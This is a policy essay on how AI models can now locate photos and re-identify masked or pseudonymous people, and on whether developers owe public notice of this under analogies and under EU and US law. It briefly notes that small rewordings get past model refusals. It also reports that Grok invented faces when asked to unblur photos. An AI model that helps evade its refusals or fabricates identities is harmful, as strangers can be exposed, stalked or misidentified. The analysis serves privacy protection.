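The person posting a photo sees the warning, but the people at risk may be the others in the picture. Posters don't always take as much care with other people's information as with their own. One student in Nezhad and colleagues' study admitted to being more careful with their own contact details than with someone else's, "which is not good". In *More than Meets the Eye* (2025), some participants felt safer sharing a photo when other people were in it, although a group photo can expose everyone it shows.

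A warning can make posters think about the other people in their photos. Users of *Imago Obscura* noticed shop workers in the background whom they hadn't considered hiding. One remembered that a person in an old photo cared a great deal about privacy, and decided to blur them before sharing it again. If the poster knows the people in a picture, the app can suggest asking them first. To contact strangers, a platform would have to identify them, and running face recognition on every passer-by would cause the harm that the warning was meant to prevent. The app should offer to cover strangers' faces instead.

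If a hospital still has the records behind an old dataset, it can write to the patients whom a test identified. The letter needs care because a relative who opens it could learn about an illness the patient had kept private. Some patients will have moved or died. If the hospital has destroyed the list that links the dataset's entries to patients, it can contact only the people the model named, and a wrong guess would send someone a letter about a stranger's illness. It would be safer to ask clinics and patient groups to pass on a general message and let worried patients get in touch.

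Former users of a closed service may be the hardest to reach. Their email addresses are often out of date, and the company may have no staff left to write to them, while copies of their posts survive elsewhere. An archive that holds the posts could display a notice beside them and accept removal requests. But it would need a way to check who wrote a post, since former users can no longer log in to prove it.

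### Whether a public notice helps attackers

A public notice can reach people whom nobody can contact directly, but attackers can read it too, and the more specific it is, the more it helps them. An attacker learns almost nothing from a notice that AI models can often work out where a photo was taken, because anyone can find that out by uploading a picture to a chatbot. But if a hospital announced that patients in its 2019 dataset were identifiable and that those who had rare operations were easiest to find, attackers would learn which data to target and which patients to look for first.

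General notices are safe to publish, but they probably don't protect many people. Greater awareness barely changed participants' behavior in Elangovan and colleagues' study. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study couldn't reliably tell which details were revealing, even after a practice question about privacy risks.

For a specific release, the hospital should first take down its own copy, then contact the patients it can reach privately, and only then publish a notice. The notice should include the name and dates of the collection, the kind of information in it and a way to ask for help. It should leave out which accounts failed the test and which details identified the patients. Even a well-written notice may lead some people to look for old copies.

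The hospital might reasonably decide against a public notice if its test identified only three patients and it has spoken to all of them, because the notice would put the other patients at more risk for little benefit. The argument for silence is much weaker if dozens of patients are exposed and the hospital can't find them. Attackers can run the same test without any announcement, and most of the patients will never learn about the danger unless somebody tells them. A hospital also has its own reasons to prefer silence, such as avoiding embarrassment and legal claims, so it shouldn't be the only one to judge whether a notice would help attackers too much.

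## Whether AI developers owe notice

A hospital usually learns from an outside study, or from a test with someone else's model, that people in an old data release can now be identified. The company that built the model could have found this out months earlier, before anyone outside could use the model. Whether the company has to tell anyone depends partly on what it knows.

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on 1,000 interviews with volunteers, in which software has replaced every name, place and organisation with a placeholder. The model names 333 speakers, 300 of them correctly. The developer knows that entity masking doesn't reliably protect interviews like these. It doesn't know which archives hold similar interviews or who their speakers are, so it can't warn the people at risk directly. But it could publish the result, send it to regulators and archives, or delay the release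 while they react. Most of the argument about notice concerns this general kind of warning.

A developer may also learn about a particular victim, for example if its monitoring detects a user who has spent a week looking for a named woman's new address. The developer then has a much stronger reason to act, but it may know only a name that many people share, and a message to the wrong person would tell a stranger about her situation. Blocking the account, and going to the police if the threat looks serious, will usually help her more than a warning that may not reach her.

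### The case for notice

A developer can know first, because it can test a model before anyone else has it. Meanwhile, people keep relying on the precaution.

The developer also caused the change. A photo posted in 2015 was hard to locate because few people would have spent an afternoon working out where it was taken. It became easier to locate because the developer built a tool that does this work in much less time, not because of anything the photo's owner did.

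Finally, the developer profits from the ability. A model that locates photos well attracts journalists who check war footage. People hiding from a former partner have reason to worry about the same ability, but they are less likely than journalists are to read model announcements.

Together, these reasons support a modest duty to give notice. A company that puts other people at greater risk, for profit and without asking them, owes them at least the information they need to protect themselves. The company can still sell the model after giving notice, and publishing a result it already has takes little work.

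The claim that developers know first is the weakest of the three in practice, since outside researchers have found most of the known failures. If developers must give notice only of failures they know about, they can avoid the duty by not testing, so a duty to give notice needs a duty to test as well.

### Software flaws, SHA-1 and faulty products

People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw but keeps it from ignoring the report. An AI developer that finds its model can defeat a privacy precaution faces a similar problem. Staying silent leaves people exposed, while publishing immediately may help attackers before anyone can respond.

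The comparison works best when the precaution is a product. Companies that make PDF redaction tools or face-blurring software can change them, and a platform that tells users it removes location data can change how it does so. A developer could warn these companies before releasing its model. But nobody maintains pseudonyms or the habit of posting holiday photos, and an update can't protect a picture that strangers have already copied.

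The retirement of SHA-1 is a closer match. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures relied on it because finding two files with the same fingerprint was supposed to take about 2⁸⁰ calculations. Researchers published a faster attack in 2005. In 2011 the US standards agency, NIST, set the end of 2013 as the deadline for government users to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures. A team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first matching pair of files in 2017 with about 2⁶³ calculations, roughly 130,000 times fewer than the original estimate. NIST has since set the end of 2030 for removing SHA-1 altogether.

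Like many privacy precautions, the hash function SHA-1 became weaker as methods and computers improved, through no fault of its users. NIST announced that it would retire SHA-1 years before the first real collision, so careful organisations had time to switch. A similar notice could tell archives to stop relying on masked names by a certain date.

However, SHA-1 was equally strong for everyone, while a pseudonym protects people who post rarely far better than people who post a lot. A single retirement date would be too early for those who post rarely and too late for those who post a lot. SHA-1 also had a ready replacement. A solid box can replace the blur over a face, but nothing comparable can replace a person's way of writing.

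Product law provides a third comparison. An influential summary of US law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, says that a seller may have to warn people about a danger it discovers after the sale. It sets four conditions, which the interview example meets to different degrees:

| Condition for a warning after sale | How it applies to masked interviews |
|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | Met for some speakers, such as a worker who criticised an employer |
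| The seller can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know of the risk | Met for large archives, but not for most speakers |
| The warning can reach them and they can act on it | Met for interviews that nobody has published yet, mostly unmet for old ones |
| The risk justifies the burden of warning | Easily met by a published result, but not by a search for every speaker |

The main weakness of this comparison is that the model works as intended and another person chooses to misuse it. A knife maker doesn't have to warn that knives can be used to stab people, because product law generally doesn't require warnings about obvious dangers. But the danger from inference is much less obvious, as the poor guesses of Wang and colleagues' participants showed.

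US drug law suggests how a developer could warn people it can't reach. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker can usually meet its duty by warning doctors, who know their patients and can explain the risk. Similarly, a developer could warn an archive or a hospital, which could then explain the risk to the people in its records.

### The case against, and the replies

Developers should test whether their models defeat a few common privacy precautions, such as stripped coordinates, masked names and pseudonyms, as outside researchers have already done. They can't be expected to provide a complete list, because they don't build a separate feature for defeating precautions. A model can locate photos, for example, because it can read signs, recognise architecture and search the web, and a developer can't list everything that such general abilities make possible.

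A warning about one model is most useful before rivals and open-weight models catch up. The open-weight model in Desai and colleagues' study named far fewer reviewers than the best closed models, so conferences that publish reviews or lists of reviewers could use that time to change their rules. Because other models will soon have the same ability, a warning about only one may seem arbitrary and penalise the honest developer. A rule that applied to every large developer would remove that unfairness.

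Material already in circulation also can't be patched. People can often choose safer ways to handle material they haven't shared yet, such as covering a face with a box or giving researchers supervised access to interviews instead of publishing them. A warning before a release can prevent harm that a later warning can't.

Most of the people at risk aren't the developer's customers, so the developer has no contract with them and no address for them. But some duties to inform already extend beyond customers. Since 1986, US law has required many industrial plants to report releases of toxic chemicals to the authorities. The authorities publish the figures, so people living nearby can learn about the releases without the plants needing their names.

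The most serious objection is that notice may teach attackers. As with a hospital's public notice, the risk is small if the notice is general. General results help defenders more, because attackers can test a model freely, while a whistleblower can't safely paste in a secret letter. The balance shifts toward attackers if the developer explains how its agent searched or which collections it succeeded on.

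A notice for the interview example might read:

> We tested this model on 1,000 interviews with volunteers after software had replaced all names, places and organisations. The model identified 30% of the speakers, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. It succeeded most often with academics. Organisations that publish interviews should not rely on automatic masking alone and should retest the collections they still control.

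That is enough for an archive to act on, and it doesn't give an attacker a method. Mentioning academics helps attackers as well as archives, but archives need to know whose interviews to check first.

If developers issued a warning with every new model, archive staff would soon stop reading the warnings. Developers could limit notices to large changes, for example when a model first identifies more than a tenth of the people in a standard test. Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but so were NIST's dates for phasing out SHA-1.

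These objections are strong against a duty to find and contact each person at risk, but weak against a duty to test common precautions and publish general results.

### Refusals and product limits

A developer could instead prevent the inference. Refusals protect people who never hear a warning, including those whose photos are already public, and nobody has to read or do anything. Whether they are better than notice depends on the situation:

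| Situation | What notice can do | What refusals can do |
|---|---|---|
| A parent is about to post a photo of their home | Prompt them to crop it | Stop strangers who use that model |
| A hospital is preparing to publish interviews | Lead it to rewrite or withhold them | Protect patients until someone uses another model |
| Someone's old posts survive in a public archive | Help them prepare for being identified | Stop casual attempts with that model |
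| An attacker runs an open-weight model | Help people who haven't yet shared anything | Nothing |
| A journalist is checking where a video was filmed | Leave the work unaffected | Block legitimate work |

Refusals work poorly at present, since models rarely refuse to name an author and small changes to a request can get around a refusal.

Refusals can mislead the people they are meant to protect. Someone who uploads a photo of their street and gets a refusal may conclude that the photo is safe, although the same model might locate it for a stranger who words the request differently. A developer that relies on refusals should therefore publish what the model can do without them.

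Limiting a chatbot's answers may sometimes work better than refusing outright. The chatbot could name only the city where a photo was taken, which would answer most travellers' questions and make a stalker's search harder. It would still help a scammer who wants to know where a victim is on holiday. The developer could offer precise answers to vetted newsrooms or rescue services, but police forces would probably be the first to apply, and the developer would have to decide whom to trust.

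Notice and refusals are most useful together. Refusals can delay attackers while the best models stay closed, and notice lets data holders use that time.

### Breach notification in the EU

No law in the EU or the US clearly requires a developer to announce that its model defeats a common precaution. The closest law seems to be the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Under the GDPR, an organisation that discovers a personal data breach must tell its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the organisation must tell them too.

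The definition of a breach excludes most inference. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, defines a breach in *Personal data breaches* as a security incident leading to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, unlawful processing without a security incident doesn't count.

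When a stranger downloads patients' accounts that a hospital has published and uses an agent to identify one of the patients, no security has failed, because the hospital intended the file to be public. A patient's lawyer could argue that publishing the accounts was itself an accidental disclosure. That argument is plausible if the patients were already identifiable in 2019, but harder to make if they became identifiable only when better models arrived, because the hospital disclosed nothing new then.

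The law might require whoever made the inference to give notice. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must generally tell that person within a month. This probably applies to an employer that uses a model to unmask an anonymous critic on its staff. Few such employers will tell the critic, and a private individual acting for purely personal reasons is exempt. That exemption doesn't cover companies that process personal data in providing the tools for such activities, so a chatbot's developer may still have obligations. However, Article 14 doesn't require notice that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

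### When anonymous data becomes personal again

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, meaning data from which nobody can identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", considering cost, time and technology. EU judges have said the chance of identification can be above zero but must be insignificant in practice, for example because identification would be impossible or illegal, or would take disproportionate effort.

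AI agents change the last of these by greatly reducing the work involved, so an effort that was disproportionate before they existed may not be now.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the test to current technology. They are still a draft, and according to PPC Land (2026) the public consultation on them ran until 30 October. Three parts matter most here:

- A holder must consider "reasonably foreseeable technological developments" as well as today's tools. It must also count methods it could reach through others. If a business partner can't identify people itself but could easily hire someone who can, the data isn't anonymous for that partner. Paying for an AI agent is cheaper than hiring an expert.
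- The holder shouldn't rely on the recipient having no motive, because motives change and identification can happen by accident, as it did with the agents that Ko and colleagues tested.
- If identification later becomes likely enough, the data becomes personal again, and the holder is accountable for what it does with that data from then on.

The EDPB also distinguishes between what a model infers from a person's own record and what it could guess about anyone similar. From the statement "Green is a popular colour", a reader might infer that a man called Connor likes green, but this doesn't make the statement personal data about Connor. One suggested test is to remove a person's record and see whether the inference still works. A model can't identify an anonymous reviewer once the review is removed, but a lender can still use other people's loans to guess that an applicant will default.

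The draft calls regular reassessment good practice but doesn't require a holder to redo an assessment made under the 2014 guidance. A hospital can therefore become responsible for personal data because of a new model, even though it has no firm duty to check and the developer doesn't have to say what the model can do. The draft discusses breach notification only when a security incident exposes information that had kept people anonymous.

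Notice from developers could help close this gap. If a developer published the result of its test on masked interviews, a data holder could hardly argue later that such identification was unforeseeable, which some holders might not welcome.

### The SRB ruling and the Digital Omnibus

Data can also be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The case that settled this followed the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte under pseudonyms, without having told the writers that Deloitte would receive them. Some of the writers complained, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that the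 SRB had broken the rules.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case, since a recipient may be unable to tell whose it is. But it held that the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and that the organisation must judge from its own point of view whether they can be identified. The SRB knew who had written each comment, so it had to tell the writers about Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify them.

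The first finding is less reassuring now that models can recognise authors. In 2018, a firm that received thousands of coded comments might have had no realistic way to identify the writers. It may have one now, if the writers have published enough under their own names or mentioned enough facts. The second finding holds up better, because a duty that applies at collection doesn't depend on what a later recipient's model can infer. Under that duty, though, people learn only the names or types of recipients and get no warning about new models.

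In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the proposal, data wouldn't necessarily be personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The EDPB and the EDPS objected. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, they wanted the law to state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

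Member states dropped the new definition. In April, the Council of the European Union's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) proposed a new Article 29a instead. It would move the "means reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding text, and the EDPB would have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

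In October the member states agreed on a position that keeps the GDPR's existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had agreed on their own position. The existing definition therefore still applied in early December 2026.

The package would also extend the deadline for reporting a breach from 72 hours to 96, which would not affect inferences that aren't breaches. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expects the change to make little difference to most companies.

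### Health records in the United States

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows records to be de-identified in two ways. Under expert determination, a qualified person must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, and document the analysis. Under Safe Harbor, the record holder must remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, full-face photos and most dates more exact than the year, and have no "actual knowledge" that somebody could use what remains to identify a person.

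An expert who signed off on a set of patient interviews as de-identified in 2019 would have to consider today's AI agents if asked to review them again. HIPAA sets no expiry date for these opinions, but some experts limit theirs to a fixed period because technology changes.

Under Safe Harbor, news about AI has much less effect. Guidance from the US health department says that knowing about studies of re-identification methods doesn't by itself amount to actual knowledge. A hospital could read that models identify a third of masked interviews, publish its own masked interviews and still comply. A notice from a developer wouldn't change that unless it concerned the hospital's own data. The rule also gives the hospital a reason not to test whether people in its release can be re-identified, because a successful test would give it the actual knowledge that rules out Safe Harbor.

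### Laws on AI developers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document what their models can and can't do. This information goes to companies that build on the models and, on request, to regulators, but not to archives or people who post photos.

Developers of the most capable models must also assess "systemic risks", which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents include violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, so large numbers of unlawful identifications might qualify on a generous reading. A model's ability to identify people isn't an incident if it is found in a test before anyone has used it.

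The accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions privacy only as an example of other risks to consider. A developer could consider privacy inference, decide that it isn't a systemic risk, and still follow the code.

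California and New York are even less likely to receive such reports. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe caused by a model or a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline but also focuses on catastrophes. A model that helped a thousand stalkers find one person each would do serious harm without causing a single incident of that size.

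Privacy International lists accountability gaps among its main concerns about AI that identifies where photos were taken. The laws above place most of the duties on data holders, who can't see inside the models. The laws' requirements for developers mainly concern much larger disasters.

### What developers have said

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and users quickly found that ChatGPT could work out where their photos were taken. The company's announcement had described how the models could examine parts of an image and search the web. According to heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, the announcement didn't explicitly mention finding locations.

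When the news site TechCrunch asked OpenAI about privacy, the company responded with a statement, quoted by PC Gamer, that listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among the benefits. OpenAI said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse. In the quoted text, it gave no figure for how often the models could locate a photo, and it did not tell people who relied on stripping coordinates from photos that this no longer hid much. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) repeated the statement in June, after a Vox article had warned about stalking.

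The statement described safeguards but did not give notice. OpenAI does promise "Notice & Transparency" in its privacy commitments, but that promise covers how it trains and uses its models and handles users' data. It does not help someone who has never used ChatGPT but whose photo a stranger uploads to it.

OpenAI came closer in its deep research system card, which warned about scattered facts. Anthropic went further and published how accurately its models located Twitter users, but it presented this as a study of military and intelligence risks, where an archivist would have little reason to look.

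After people used Grok to unblur faces in the Epstein photos, xAI's visible response was that Grok began to ignore most such requests. This prevented many new false faces, but it gave people who had already seen the earlier ones no indication that Grok had invented them.

Anthropic was both the developer and the data holder when Li identified some of the scientists it had interviewed. Anthropic had none of the usual excuses, but it only clarified the consent terms and left the transcripts online. A developer may not give a useful warning even when it knows about a problem and holds the data.

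### Dividing the duty

One option is to leave nearly all the responsibility with data holders, roughly as the law does now. They know what they published, may still have people's addresses and can withdraw their own copies. A large hospital could manage this if it regularly retested the data it had published. A local history society with 200 recorded interviews probably couldn't, and a person who posts photos or writes under a pseudonym often has no data holder.

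Another approach follows the drug-maker model. Developers would test common precautions before each major release and publish the results in one place, in a standard form. Data holders would check their own collections against those results and decide whom to contact. Platforms would do the same for their users, for example by warning someone about to post a photo of their home, or by telling account holders that their old photos still have coordinates attached. Each organisation would then handle the risks it can see. The main weakness is that developers would be testing their own models and would have a commercial reason to choose easy tests.

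A third option is for a public body to announce when a privacy precaution is no longer safe, as NIST did for SHA-1. Developers would send it their results in confidence shortly before a release, and it would warn the makers of redaction and blurring tools first. It would then publish advice such as "treat automatically masked interviews as identifiable from March". No single developer would be put at a disadvantage by reporting honestly, and archives would get one warning instead of one from every company. No existing agency has this job, and whichever body took it on would need staff who can repeat the tests, the power to demand results, and a way to give different advice for a famous novelist and someone who has posted twice.

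These schemes differ most on old material that nobody maintains. When a forum has closed but copies of its posts survive, no data holder can contact the writers and no platform can show them a warning. Only the developers and whoever keeps the copies are left to act. A developer can't find the writers either, but it can make its model refuse to identify them, which may help them more than any notice would.
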